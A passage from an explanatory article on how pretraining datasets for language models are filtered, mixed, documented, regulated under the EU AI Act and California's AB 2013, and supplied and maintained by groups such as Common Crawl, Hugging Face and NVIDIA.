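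Running a large language model over billions of pages costs too much, so Liang used the model's decisions to train a cascade of three small models: a fastText classifier, a transformer (the usual design for language models) with 26 million parameters, and a 68-million-parameter version of BERT, an older kind of model that reads text without generating it. Cascades save money because the cheapest model can deal with the easy cases, leaving fewer pages for the others. This cascade matched the large model's decisions to keep or reject a page 94.6% of the time, and it produced the final dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens.

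Whether 94.6% agreement is good depends on how many pages the large model keeps. If it keeps 100 pages out of 1,000, a useless program that rejected every page would still agree with it 90% of the time. At 94.6% agreement, the cascade and the large model disagree on 54 of the 1,000 pages. In the worst case, all 54 are good pages that the cascade threw away, which is more than half of the 100 that the large model kept.

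*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the Russian company Yandex's report on its model, describes a case where a reassuring accuracy figure hid losses like these. A classifier with 0.5 billion parameters did about as well on classification scores as one with 8 billion, but the two ranked pages very differently. Benchmark scores rose when the team added pages that the larger classifier rated highly, so the smaller one had been rejecting valuable text. The team also searched the web for documents that would help answer factual questions. Of the useful documents among the top five results, 41% were missing from the team's raw corpus, 24% were in it but had been filtered out, and 35% had passed the filters. The filters had therefore removed about two fifths of the useful documents the team had collected. The team's solution was also a cascade, designed to reject little in the early stages.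 It keeps about 95% of relevant documents and uses less than a tenth of the computation needed to run the large classifier on everything, which would have taken over 200,000 processor-hours.

In a more direct test, data from Liang's cascade lowered the best bits per byte of the models with 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters by a further 5.3–9.1% compared with the large model's own output. This is surprising because the cascade imitates the large model. A likely explanation is that the cascade uses so little compute that it can process many more pages, which gave the models more fresh text to learn from. In that case, the gain comes from quantity and is weak evidence of whether the cascade or the large model makes better decisions.

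### Fitting a mixture

A classifier gives each page a score, but curators must still decide how much of each kind of text to use. Marin's Datakit sets these amounts by experiment. It sorts documents into 40 topics using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. A separate program puts each document into one of five quality bands, with different thresholds for code, prose and mathematics. Combining the topics and quality bands gives 200 buckets.

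A mixture is a list of 200 weights, w₁ to w₂₀₀, which add up to 1 and give the share of training tokens from each bucket. The Marin team trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures and tested each of them. It then fitted a regression, a formula that estimates the benchmark score from the weights:

score ≈ f(w₁, w₂, …, w₂₀₀).

The formula takes almost no time to evaluate, so the team can test a huge number of mixtures without training a model on each. If the formula only multiplied each weight by a constant and added up the results, the top-scoring mixture would always put the whole budget into the single best bucket. A useful formula has to reflect diminishing returns, or the fact that some kinds of text help more in combination.

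A thousand runs is not many for this purpose, because that is about five per bucket and 19,900 pairs of buckets could affect each other. The estimates are probably most reliable for mixtures that resemble the ones the team tried.

The approach has an advantage over a single cutoff because it can keep poor text at a low weight. Held argues that lower-quality documents are still useful, since much of the text a model processes in use will be messy. Good documents can appear several times. Suppose a bucket holds 1% of Marin's 23.11 trillion remaining tokens, and the mixture gives it 5% of an 18-trillion-token run. The run would draw 0.9 trillion tokens from a bucket of 0.23 trillion, so each document would appear about four times.

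### Strict filters run out of text

A stricter filter raises the average quality of a corpus but leaves less of it. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) found that training on the same text up to about four times was nearly as good as training on fresh text, and that further repeats added less and less. The table shows how many times a model trained on each dataset alone would have to go through it to reach 18 trillion tokens, the length of the training run planned for Marin's largest model.

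| Dataset | What counts as good text | Tokens | Passes in an 18-trillion-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Pages useful for teaching in schools | 1.3 trillion | 14 |
| DCLM-Baseline | Answers to instructions and questions | 3.8 trillion | 4.7 |
| Nemotron-CC | Pages that at least one of three classifiers rates highly, plus rewritten text | 6.3 trillion | 2.9 |
| Atlantic-CC | Pages that fit a written specification | 17.1 trillion | 1.1 |

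Based on published sizes, Atlantic-CC is 4.5 times as large as DCLM's corpus, much less than the 13.5 times that Liang measured on a shared pool. The teams started from different snapshots and presumably removed duplicates differently, so such ratios depend heavily on what each team counted.

The best cutoff also depends on the test. The FineWeb team found that a higher cutoff for educational value improved results on tests of knowledge and reasoning but lowered them on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense. It also released a 5.4-trillion-token version with a cutoff of 2 instead of 3. The smaller, stricter dataset may well be better for a short training run, but a long run would use it up, so a curator who tests only with short runs will tend to filter too strictly.

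### From small models to large ones

All these methods assume that a dataset that is better for a small model will also be better for a large one. *DataDecide* (Magnusson et al., 2025), a project at the Allen Institute for AI, tested this by training models of several sizes on 25 different corpora. In about 80% of pairs, the corpus that was better for a model with 150 million parameters was also better for one with 1 billion. Small runs are therefore very useful for ruling out bad data, but they pick the wrong corpus in the remaining pairs. A model with 1 billion parameters is also tiny by current standards. Patel and Han's budget was about 1/100,000 of the budget for Magic's largest run.

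Short runs also cannot show whether better data improves the final model or only makes it learn faster. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, call the first effect advancement and the second acceleration. They argue that selecting data can produce advancement only if the original training text differs from the text on which the model has to do well. When the two already match, curation only saves compute, which is valuable but would stop mattering in a long enough run.

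Wang and colleagues propose a check that takes little compute and can be run before filtering. A curator trains a model on the uncurated data and compares its loss on that data with its loss on the target text. A gap between the two indicates that curation may raise final performance. On this view, the choice of target matters more than the filtering method, and choosing a target means deciding what the model should be good at.

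### Leaked test questions

If curators judge data by benchmark scores, they have to keep benchmark questions out of it, and quality filters make this harder. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe the problem in *Gaperon*, the report on a family of French and English models. Many benchmarks consist of exam questions with answers, so a web page containing a leaked test resembles the educational pages and question-and-answer forums that popular classifiers score highly. If a filter keeps 10% of all pages but every page with a leaked test, the share of such pages in the corpus rises tenfold. Curators running a matched comparison would then credit the filter with the higher scores, though part of the improvement would come from memorised answers.

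Godey and colleagues chose their own data for the quality of its language. Their models wrote more fluent and coherent text but did poorly on benchmarks. When they continued training on a mixture that deliberately included test sets, the scores became competitive and the quality of the writing fell only moderately. The experiment shows how much benchmark rankings can differ from rankings by writing quality. It doesn't show how much of the measured gain from DCLM or FineWeb-Edu comes from leaked questions, since those filters also select text that is useful in its own right. Decontamination misses some leaked questions, so new or private questions are a better check.

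### Whose writing scores well

Classifiers can also favour some groups' writing over others'. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt OpenAI's filter for GPT-3, which used Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit as its examples of good text. When they ran it on articles from American high school newspapers, it was more likely to rate an article as high quality if the school was large and in a wealthy, educated, urban area. The ratings also did not correspond to factual reliability or literary acclaim.

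GPT-3's filter is old, and newer filters use different examples, so they may favour different groups, but they have similar blind spots. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined pages that a classifier built like DCLM's had scored strangely, and suggests that the classifier had learned to treat news articles, and perhaps anything not in question-and-answer form, as low quality. The paper proposes a rival method, so its choice of cases may be unfavourable to the classifier, but the result is unsurprising because nearly all of the classifier's good examples are answers to questions.

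A curator can make a convincing case for a filter by showing that models do no worse on benchmarks without the rejected text, but only if the benchmarks include the kinds of writing that the filter removes. The benchmarks are mostly exams in standard English, so a model can lose much of its knowledge of a dialect or a community without scoring lower on them.

### Capability is not safety

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models' pretraining loss and use it to inform shared safety standards. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the proposal in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but objected that the measure leaves out post-training and that differences in tokenizers and training data distort comparisons. Measuring loss in bits per byte corrects for the differences in tokenizers, but not for the differences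 in training data or the omission of post-training.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with figures that support the objection about post-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a capability index, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Both sides treat pretraining loss as a sign of a model's capability but disagree about how good a sign it is. Curators comparing datasets count a low loss as a success, though it may also be a reason for more caution about the model.

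Curators can't establish that a corpus is safe with any of the measures in this section. A thousand clear guides to making a nerve agent, at 1,000 tokens each, would make up less than a ten-millionth of Atlantic-CC, far too little to noticeably change an average score over ten benchmarks.

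## What do written standards and laws require of a dataset?

Written standards and laws mostly require dataset builders to record facts about their data and follow certain procedures. Hardly any set a minimum level of quality, so they serve a different purpose from the benchmark scores that curators rely on. A dataset could meet most of these requirements and still contain instructions for making a weapon.

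### Documentation

The best-known proposal for documenting data is *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They took the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply each component with a sheet listing its properties and limits. A dataset's creators answer several dozen questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, which uses they advise against, how they distribute it and who will maintain it.

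In the same year, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, which focus on the people behind the text. Curators state which variety of a language the text is in, who wrote or spoke it and in what situation, and who labelled it. They can do this for a small collection of interviews, but not for billions of crawled pages. Dodge and colleagues, for example, had to use a model to estimate how much African American English C4's word filter had removed.

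Croissant, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. A Croissant file gives a dataset's name, creators and licence, lists its files, and describes the fields in each record, so that search engines can find the dataset and training software can load it. An optional extension covers how the creators collected and labelled the data. A program can check that the licence field is filled in, but not that the licence is correct.

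Many creators leave these questions unanswered. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined 7,433 dataset pages on Hugging Face. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had a page with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of the datasets with no downloads. The section on considerations for use, where creators are supposed to discuss biases and limitations, had the least text.

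The answers on a completed form can also be wrong. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traced the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets, most of them for post-training, back to their sources. Popular hosting sites listed no licence for over 70% of the datasets, and the error rate in the licence labels was above 50%. The group cut the share with no known licence to about 30% by searching papers and original repositories by hand. A licence is one of the simplest facts about a dataset, so a completed form is weak evidence on harder questions, such as whether the text contains anything dangerous.

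### ISO/IEC 5259

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a five-part standard on data quality for machine learning, ISO/IEC 5259. *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024), a technical report from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, describes each part.

| Part | Subject | Contents |
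|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview | Terms, concepts and examples |
| 2 | Measures | A model of data quality, ways to measure it, and guidance on reporting the results |
| 3 | Management | Requirements for running a quality process, with no fixed methods or metrics |
| 4 | Process | Common steps for acquiring, preparing, labelling and evaluating data |
| 5 | Governance | A framework for a company's board or other governing body to oversee the work |

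Part 2 is the closest to a definition of good data. Many of its measures are simple ratios. In simplified form, three of them are

completeness = values present / values that should be present,

label accuracy = correct labels / labels checked,

representativeness = relevant groups found in the data / relevant groups in the setting where the system will operate.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patient records with 20 fields each, and 6,000 of the 200,000 fields are empty. Completeness is 194,000 / 200,000, or 97%. If doctors check 500 diagnoses and find 15 mistakes, label accuracy is also 97%. If the hospital treats patients in eight age bands and the records cover seven, representativeness is 7/8. The hospital decides whether these figures are good enough, because Part 2 is meant to help organisations meet their own targets.

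The CEN-CENELEC report TR 18115 maps the many existing standards and European laws on data and collects their definitions, but it contains no requirements of its own. It takes its definition of data quality from an older ISO/IEC standard, which defines quality as the degree to which data meets stated and implied needs in specified conditions. Under this definition, judging the quality of a corpus requires saying what it is for.

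### Trillions of unlabelled tokens

Part 2 builds on older standards for structured data, and its measures fit hospital records much better than web pages. Pretraining text has no separate labels; the "label" at each position is whatever the author wrote next. Every label is therefore present and correct, so a corpus of conspiracy theories would score 100% on both label completeness and label correctness.

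Completeness is difficult to measure for web data because a web page has no list of fields to fill in, and nobody has a list of everything a web corpus should contain. A curator can still measure it for a particular purpose, much as Yandex's team did when it searched for documents that would help answer factual questions. A different set of questions would have given a different figure.

Correctness looks more manageable, because curators can estimate the share of documents with errors from a random sample, and the sample size they need hardly depends on the size of the corpus. If they check 1,000 documents and find serious factual errors in 5%, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, whether the corpus has a million documents or 16 billion. Deciding what counts as an error is harder. A novel is full of false statements, and an accurate record of a forum argument may contain nothing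 but the users' mistaken claims.

Sampling also fails for rare material, which matters most for safety. If one document in a million contains working instructions for a weapon, a collection of 16 billion documents, about the size of Marin's, contains 16,000 such documents. A sample of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of including one. To be 95% confident that the share is below one in a million, reviewers would have to read about 3 million documents and find nothing. At a minute each, this would take one person about 25 working years.

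Written standards only partly address web-scale datasets. TR 18115 lists "Big volume of data" among its potential challenges and gives it less than a page. Part 3 of ISO/IEC 5259 lets an organisation adapt the process and methods to its own circumstances, so the builder of a web corpus could choose different measures but would have to work out what they are. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act also allows some leeway, requiring the data behind certain AI systems to be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. That qualification makes it possible to comply with imperfect data, but a pretraining corpus has no single purpose by which to judge it.

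### A European standard in draft

CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard, prEN 18284, to support Article 10. Work began in September 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN. The standard is to set requirements for creating and managing datasets, from design and collection onwards, and provide methods for measuring representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. It will apply to any kind of data and any AI technology.

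James Davenport, a University of Bath professor who leads the working group responsible for the June 2025 draft, outlined it in a talk, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025).

| Clause | Subject | Topics include |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Governance | Planning before any collection begins |
| 7 | Raw data | Planted or "poisoned" data, reducing bias |
| 8 | Annotations | Poisoned labels, reducing bias in labels |
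| 9 | Release | Standard terms for describing the dataset |
| 10 | Maintenance | Retirement of the dataset |
| 11 | Use in AI | Keeping test data independent of training data |

The draft standard has separate clauses for raw data and annotations, so a builder could apply much of it to unlabelled text. It also covers poisoned data and leaked test questions, which benchmark scores tend not to reveal. Clause 11 requires test data to be "semantically" independent of the training data, which would presumably rule out exact copies as well as the paraphrased and translated test questions that decontamination usually misses. Retiring a public dataset will be harder than retiring a private one, because the maintainer can take down the original but not the copies that other people have downloaded.

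Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards service, still listed the standard as under development in July 2026, although a companion standard on quality management, EN 18286, had already been published. CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to speed up their AI standards. They can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version if the response to the public consultation is positive, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS lists datasets among the subjects of the fast-tracked drafts, and reports critics' objection that smaller drafting groups and fewer steps weaken the principle of consensus. Davenport complained in 2025 that too few people were contributing, particularly on dataset governance and life cycles.

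After publication, the standard would still need to be listed in the EU's Official Journal before it had legal force. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission lists a standard only after checking that it reflects the law accurately. A company that follows a listed standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators assume it meets the matching legal requirements unless they find otherwise.

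Article 10 also applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so the developer of a general chatbot does not have to meet it. If a company later builds a high-risk system on the same model, Article 10 does not make clear how far back into the pretraining data the company would have to look. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

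### GPT-NL's acceptance procedure

In *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) describe the written criteria they applied to each source in the public corpus for GPT-NL, a Dutch language model that the Netherlands' Ministry of Economic Affairs is funding. The corpus contains about 36 billion tokens of Dutch, 207 billion of English, 232 billion of code and 48 billion in other languages, mainly German and Danish.

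A source has to be useful for the model, lawful to use, and free of large amounts of harmful or biased text. Usefulness depends on what the model is for. The team wants the model to interpret documents that users supply, so they did not try to collect every fact on the web. They accepted only text whose licence allowed commercial use with no condition other than naming the author, which excluded Wikipedia. To limit harm, they preferred sources that someone had already curated or moderated.

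The team then takes each source through the following steps.

1. Staff gather whatever is known about the source, often by talking to the people who created it.
2. They run a representative sample through the first stages of the cleaning pipeline, which scores the text on five languages and 11 simple properties such as repeated lines.
3. Reviewers read examples at different scores, especially those that only just pass or fail, and adjust the limits for that source. A language filter may give a Dutch dialect a low score for Dutch, for example, so a source with a lot of dialect needs a looser limit.
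4. The team processes the full source with the new limits, then removes personal details, harmful language and duplicates.
5. In a final risk analysis, the team considers harmful language, leftover personal details and low quality. It can still reject the source. If it accepts the source, it publishes a risk level, and the model generally sees high-risk sources fewer times during training.

This is close to what "vetted" ought to mean, but it still relies heavily on judgement. Van Oort and colleagues knowingly accepted archive collections with a lot of harmful content because they considered the historical record of Dutch culture more important. They documented the exception and advise others to inspect the collections before using them.

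They checked 100 documents by hand for personal details that the program had missed and found none. With a random sample of that size, the true share of documents with missed details could still be as high as 3%.

Careful checking also leaves much less text. The team helped create a separate dataset of web pages with Creative Commons licences, whose Dutch part contains 2.76 billion tokens. To be certain about the licences, it kept only Dutch material from sites that staff had checked by hand, which left 37 million words, under 2% of the total. Municipal council documents are the largest source of Dutch in the finished corpus, at 14.1 billion tokens. Van Oort and colleagues acknowledge that the corpus has little recent information about the world compared with web datasets.

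### The EU's public summary of training content

Unlike Article 10, Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission released on 24 July 2025. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline".

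The template has three sections. In the first, developers identify the model and give the kinds and approximate amounts of data. In the second, they describe their sources: public datasets, private datasets, crawled sites, user data, machine-generated data and any other sources. In the third, they explain how they respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content. The summary has to cover every stage of training. The most specific requirement, as described by the law firm Pinsent Masons, is a list of the top 10% of crawled domains, ranked by how much content the developer took from each. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

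Developers can leave out a good deal. They do not have to identify individual works, and if their use of a private dataset is not publicly known, they need only describe it in general terms. The template has a separate question for datasets licensed commercially from rights holders. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model discloses only the data it added. Developers also report amounts only in broad ranges, so one with 2 billion tokens of text and one with 9 trillion would both tick the box for "1 billion to 10 trillion".

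The section on processing has no question about dangerous but legal material. A developer could use an optional field to report removing detailed virology from its corpus, but would not have to disclose keeping it. Journalists' and authors' groups wanted more detail for enforcing copyright, and the European Federation of Journalists accused the Commission of giving in to large technology companies.

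The obligation took effect in stages:

| Date | What changed or will change |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Developers must publish a summary for each new model |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the rule |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 also need a summary, with any unavoidable gaps explained |

The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrections and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. More than 30 of the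 companies that received them had published no summary and had not taken part in informal talks.

### What developers have published

Most large developers had published no summary of their training content before enforcement began. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from other developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They scored all five on 242 checks, such as whether the developer had given a contact address, and gave more weight to the important ones.

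| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

Phi-4's document lacked whole sections, and Microsoft answered one question about data sources by stating that it follows the law on personal information. GPT-NL's team had used Phi-4 to rewrite facts from the Wikidata database, a traceable source, as natural Dutch, but Phi-4's own training set was not traceable.

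These percentages measure the documents and provide little information about the data. Bria AI trained its image model only on licensed material, for which the template requires little detail, so it could score well with a short summary. The scoring is stricter than the law because Blankvoort and colleagues counted optional fields as mandatory. One of them scored each summary and another then checked the scores with the first, so the lack of recorded disagreement is not strong evidence that independent reviewers would agree.

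Far more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement. AI Accountability Lab, the same research group at Trinity College Dublin, reported 39 by 7 August in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Its online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80, along with 46 models that appear to need a summary and lack one. Some of the increase may come from more searching, but the large companies that had published nothing in January have now published summaries for at least some of their models. The threat of fines seems to have persuaded developers to publish summaries, though it has done less to improve their quality. Most of the 64 summaries graded so far get a C or C+ for transparency, including those from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. All the A grades went to smaller European developers such as Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and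 OpenLLM France.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. OpenAI discloses that it used more than 10 trillion tokens of text, but the only public dataset it names is Common Crawl. In the template's field for the most relevant domains, it lists types of site, such as academic repositories and government resources. It dates its crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded, so some of that data presumably came from someone else's crawl. It also lists measures that its screening for illegal content "may include".

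The AI Accountability Lab found the same gaps elsewhere. In August it reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, and that most of those using Common Crawl did not identify the snapshots. Naming the snapshots would take a developer one line, and researchers could then download them and look for dangerous or planted text. They would still not know which pages the developer had filtered out.

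### California's law

California has a similar law, AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI systems released to the public since January 2022 must post a "high-level summary" of their training data. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists the 12 items the summary must cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, when the developer collected it, and whether the developer used synthetic data. Systems built solely for security, for operating aircraft or for national defence are exempt.

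The Californian summary must also describe any cleaning or modification of the data and the reason for it. A developer that filtered its corpus for safety could report the filtering there, whereas the EU template has only an optional field for it. However, the law does not define how detailed a high-level summary has to be, and California had issued no official guidance on what developers may withhold as trade secrets. Developers do not have to provide a list of domains, so a company could comply with both laws and outsiders could still be unable to check any page of its training data.

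## Who builds and maintains public datasets?

A few organisations supply most of the text in public training datasets, and hardly any of them handles every step. Archives collect raw material, other groups refine it into clean corpora, and projects such as Marin combine those corpora to train models. Later projects rely on earlier ones to keep their files online, correct mistakes and handle requests from people who want their work removed.

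### From archive to training run

The largest datasets in Marin's catalogue draw on three archives, according to Held: Common Crawl, the Internet Archive and Software Heritage, which collects computer code. The Internet Archive launched its first crawlers in 1996 and has saved more than a trillion web pages, according to SAN's *More than 340 newspapers block the Wayback Machine*. People read these pages through a website called the Wayback Machine.

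The Internet Archive is much more restrictive than Common Crawl. Nieman Lab's *Over 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (2026) reports that the archive's terms allow only scholarship and research, and that it limits bulk downloads. Hundreds of American news sites still restrict its crawlers because publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the archive. No publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that a company has done so. But HPLT, an EU-funded language-technology project, builds its training datasets partly from some of the archive's crawls.

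HPLT is one of four large refiners in Marin's catalogue, along with the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), Hugging Face and NVIDIA. Smaller groups supply more specialised text. EleutherAI has contributed scientific papers, patents and court decisions, Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative has contributed scanned library books, and the French company Pleias has contributed a corpus of openly licensed and out-of-copyright text.

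### A few suppliers

Marin publishes the number of tokens it takes from each source. The table groups 100 of these entries by supplier. The entries total 18.0 trillion tokens before deduplication and leave out AI2's main corpus, Dolma, so NVIDIA and Hugging Face probably have smaller shares of the full 25.25 trillion than in the table.

| Supplier | Tokens (trillions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 9.84 | 55% |
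| Hugging Face | 5.58 | 31% |
| Pleias | 1.02 | 6% |
| EleutherAI and partners | 0.69 | 4% |
| HPLT | 0.61 | 3% |
| Institutional Data Initiative | 0.20 | 1% |
| Everyone else | 0.07 | Under 1% |

Of the 100 entries, 14 contain 80% of the tokens. The largest, a set of medium-quality web pages from NVIDIA, has 2.1 trillion tokens. That is about 1.4 million times as many as the smallest, a collection of essays from the *Public Domain Review*.

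Machines have rewritten or translated much of this text since people posted it on the web. About 60% of NVIDIA's tokens are machine-written, and over half of Hugging Face's come from a dataset that pairs pages in other languages with English machine translations. Any mistakes added in the process may spread to every model trained on the text.

Hosting is even more concentrated. Marin downloads 99 of the 100 entries from Hugging Face, including all of NVIDIA's. Common Crawl keeps its archive on Amazon's servers, but since April 2026 it has also copied some snapshots to Hugging Face, according to its user guide.

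### Who pays, and on what terms

| Maintainer | Main funding | Current text datasets | Terms | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Its founder's family foundation, AI companies, other donors | Raw web snapshots | Its own terms of use | Monthly |
| AI2 | Philanthropy and research grants | Dolma 3 | ODC-By | With new Olmo models |
| Hugging Face | Investors and paying customers | FineWeb, FineWeb2, FinePDFs, FineTranslations | ODC-By | Irregular |
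| NVIDIA | Chip sales | Nemotron-CC v2 and v2.1, plus sets for code, mathematics and reasoning | Mostly its own Data Agreement for Model Training | Numbered versions |
| HPLT | EU research funding | HPLT 3.0 | CC0 | Numbered versions |

ODC-By is an open licence that requires users to credit the dataset's maker, and under CC0 the maker gives up all its rights. Both cover only the maker's own contribution, not the web pages in the dataset. NVIDIA wrote its own agreement for most of its data, so anyone who wants to redistribute or adapt that data has to read the agreement.

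NVIDIA has a commercial reason to give data away, since organisations that train models need its chips. In 2025 NVIDIA and the US National Science Foundation together committed $152 million to work on open models at AI2, another refiner.

Common Crawl is much smaller, with about 18 staff. Gil Elbaz, the technology entrepreneur who founded it, still chairs the board, and his family's foundation was almost its only donor for 15 years, until 2023. That year the foundation gave $500,000 of the $1.3 million Common Crawl received, according to Cause IQ, which compiles tax filings. OpenAI and Anthropic gave $250,000 each, according to an investigation by *The Atlantic* excerpted in Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'*.

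The News/Media Alliance, an American publishers' group, calculated that over 60% of Common Crawl's donations in 2024 came from donors with close ties to generative AI companies or data brokers, according to PPC Land (2026). The group is in a dispute with Common Crawl, and its choice of which donors count as AI-linked is debatable, but the figure is plausible. Grantable's *Commoncrawl Foundation*, another summary of tax filings, lists $500,000 from the Elbaz foundation in 2024 and total revenue of about $1.5 million, so about two thirds came from other sources.

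Skrenta (2025), Common Crawl's executive director, wrote in *Setting the Record Straight* that recent donations from AI companies and others were "a small fraction of our overall operating needs", and that no donor controls what Common Crawl collects or removes. The first statement is hard to reconcile with the filings, unless "operating needs" includes the hosting that Amazon provides free. Storing 10 pebibytes would cost about $2.5 million a year at roughly Amazon's list price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, which is more than all the donations. However, Amazon also develops AI models, so including the hosting would increase the AI industry's share of Common Crawl's support.

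### Upkeep

Maintainers continue to add material to datasets after releasing them. By mid-2025, Hugging Face had extended FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to more than 18.5 trillion. But a new version may contain little new human writing. About 94% of the 2.5 trillion tokens that Marin takes from Nemotron-CC v2.1 are machine-written.

They also correct errors and describe the ones they can't fix. Common Crawl keeps a public list of known faults, including the size limit that used to cut long files short. It raised the limit from 1 to 5 mebibytes in March 2025, but long files in older snapshots are still incomplete. It has also added labels from IBM for page quality and subject, so users can select pages without running their own classifier.

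Maintainers also handle requests to remove data. Hugging Face has a form for people who find their personal details in FineWeb, and a page for programmers who want their code taken out of the Stack, a collection of source code. Publishers can use robots.txt to ask crawlers not to collect their pages, or write to a maintainer to request removal.

In September 2025, Common Crawl began publishing an Opt-Out Registry of the legal opt-out requests it receives, because many users of its data did not know about them (Common Crawl, 2025). A developer could use the registry to remove pages from publishers that have opted out from an older snapshot, but the News/Media Alliance complains that the registry includes no instruction to do this.

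Deleting a document from one dataset does not automatically delete it from others. If Common Crawl deleted an article, FineWeb would still contain it until Hugging Face removed it, and models already trained on it would not change.

### Takedowns and repeatable experiments

Marin publishes code that downloads each dataset from its original maintainer, rather than republishing copies. Held explains that this keeps credit and control with the creators. If a maintainer takes down all or part of a dataset, anyone who later runs Marin's code will get only what remains. Marin therefore gives priority to people who withdraw their work over researchers who need the same data to repeat an experiment.

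Marin's catalogue usually specifies an exact version of each dataset, which protects an experiment from routine changes such as a new filter, but not from withdrawals of data. Hugging Face regularly updates the Stack v3, the latest edition of its code collection, to respect opt-outs, so two teams that download it a few months apart may get slightly different datasets. Held accepts this drawback as necessary.

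How much withdrawn files matter depends on what researchers are studying. If programmers withdrew one file in a thousand between two downloads, a model's average score on coding tests would probably not change measurably. But a researcher studying whether models repeat rare files word for word might find that some of those files are gone, and that the programmers who withdrew them are the ones whose code the model had been repeating. Maintainers could reduce the problem by computing a hash (a short identifying code) for each document, as deduplication programs do, and publishing the hashes for each version. Later researchers could then work out how much was missing and which documents they should delete from their own copies, without anyone republishing the text.

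Marin's choice also makes it more dependent on its suppliers. If NVIDIA withdrew its datasets, a newcomer trying to repeat Marin's work would lack more than half of the text listed in the table above.

### The dispute over Common Crawl's archive

Several publishers say that Common Crawl promised to remove their articles but kept them. The *New York Times* asked for removal in July 2023, and the Rights Alliance, which represents Danish media companies, did so a year later. The Rights Alliance announced in *Common Crawl web archive stops illegal copying of Danish media houses' content* (2024) that Common Crawl had agreed to stop crawling its members' sites. That December, Common Crawl's lawyer told the group that about half of its members' archived material was gone, according to PPC Land.

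In November 2025, *The Atlantic* reported that articles from the *Times* and the Danish publishers were still in Common Crawl's archive. A search of Common Crawl's index for nytimes.com returned "no captures" for every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained *Times* articles. PPC Land adds that files in the archive showed no changes since 2016.

*The Atlantic* also explained how articles from subscription sites got into the archive. Many news sites send the full text to every visitor, then run a program in the browser that hides it from people who have not paid. Common Crawl's crawler never runs that program, so it saves the whole article.

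On the day of publication, Skrenta denied lying to publishers and said that Common Crawl does not log in to sites or evade access restrictions. Its archive files follow a format that archivists use worldwide, and editing a published file would break it. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl therefore leaves the addresses out of later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public search tools. Skrenta said that the process was complex and ongoing, and that Common Crawl had never called it instantaneous or complete.

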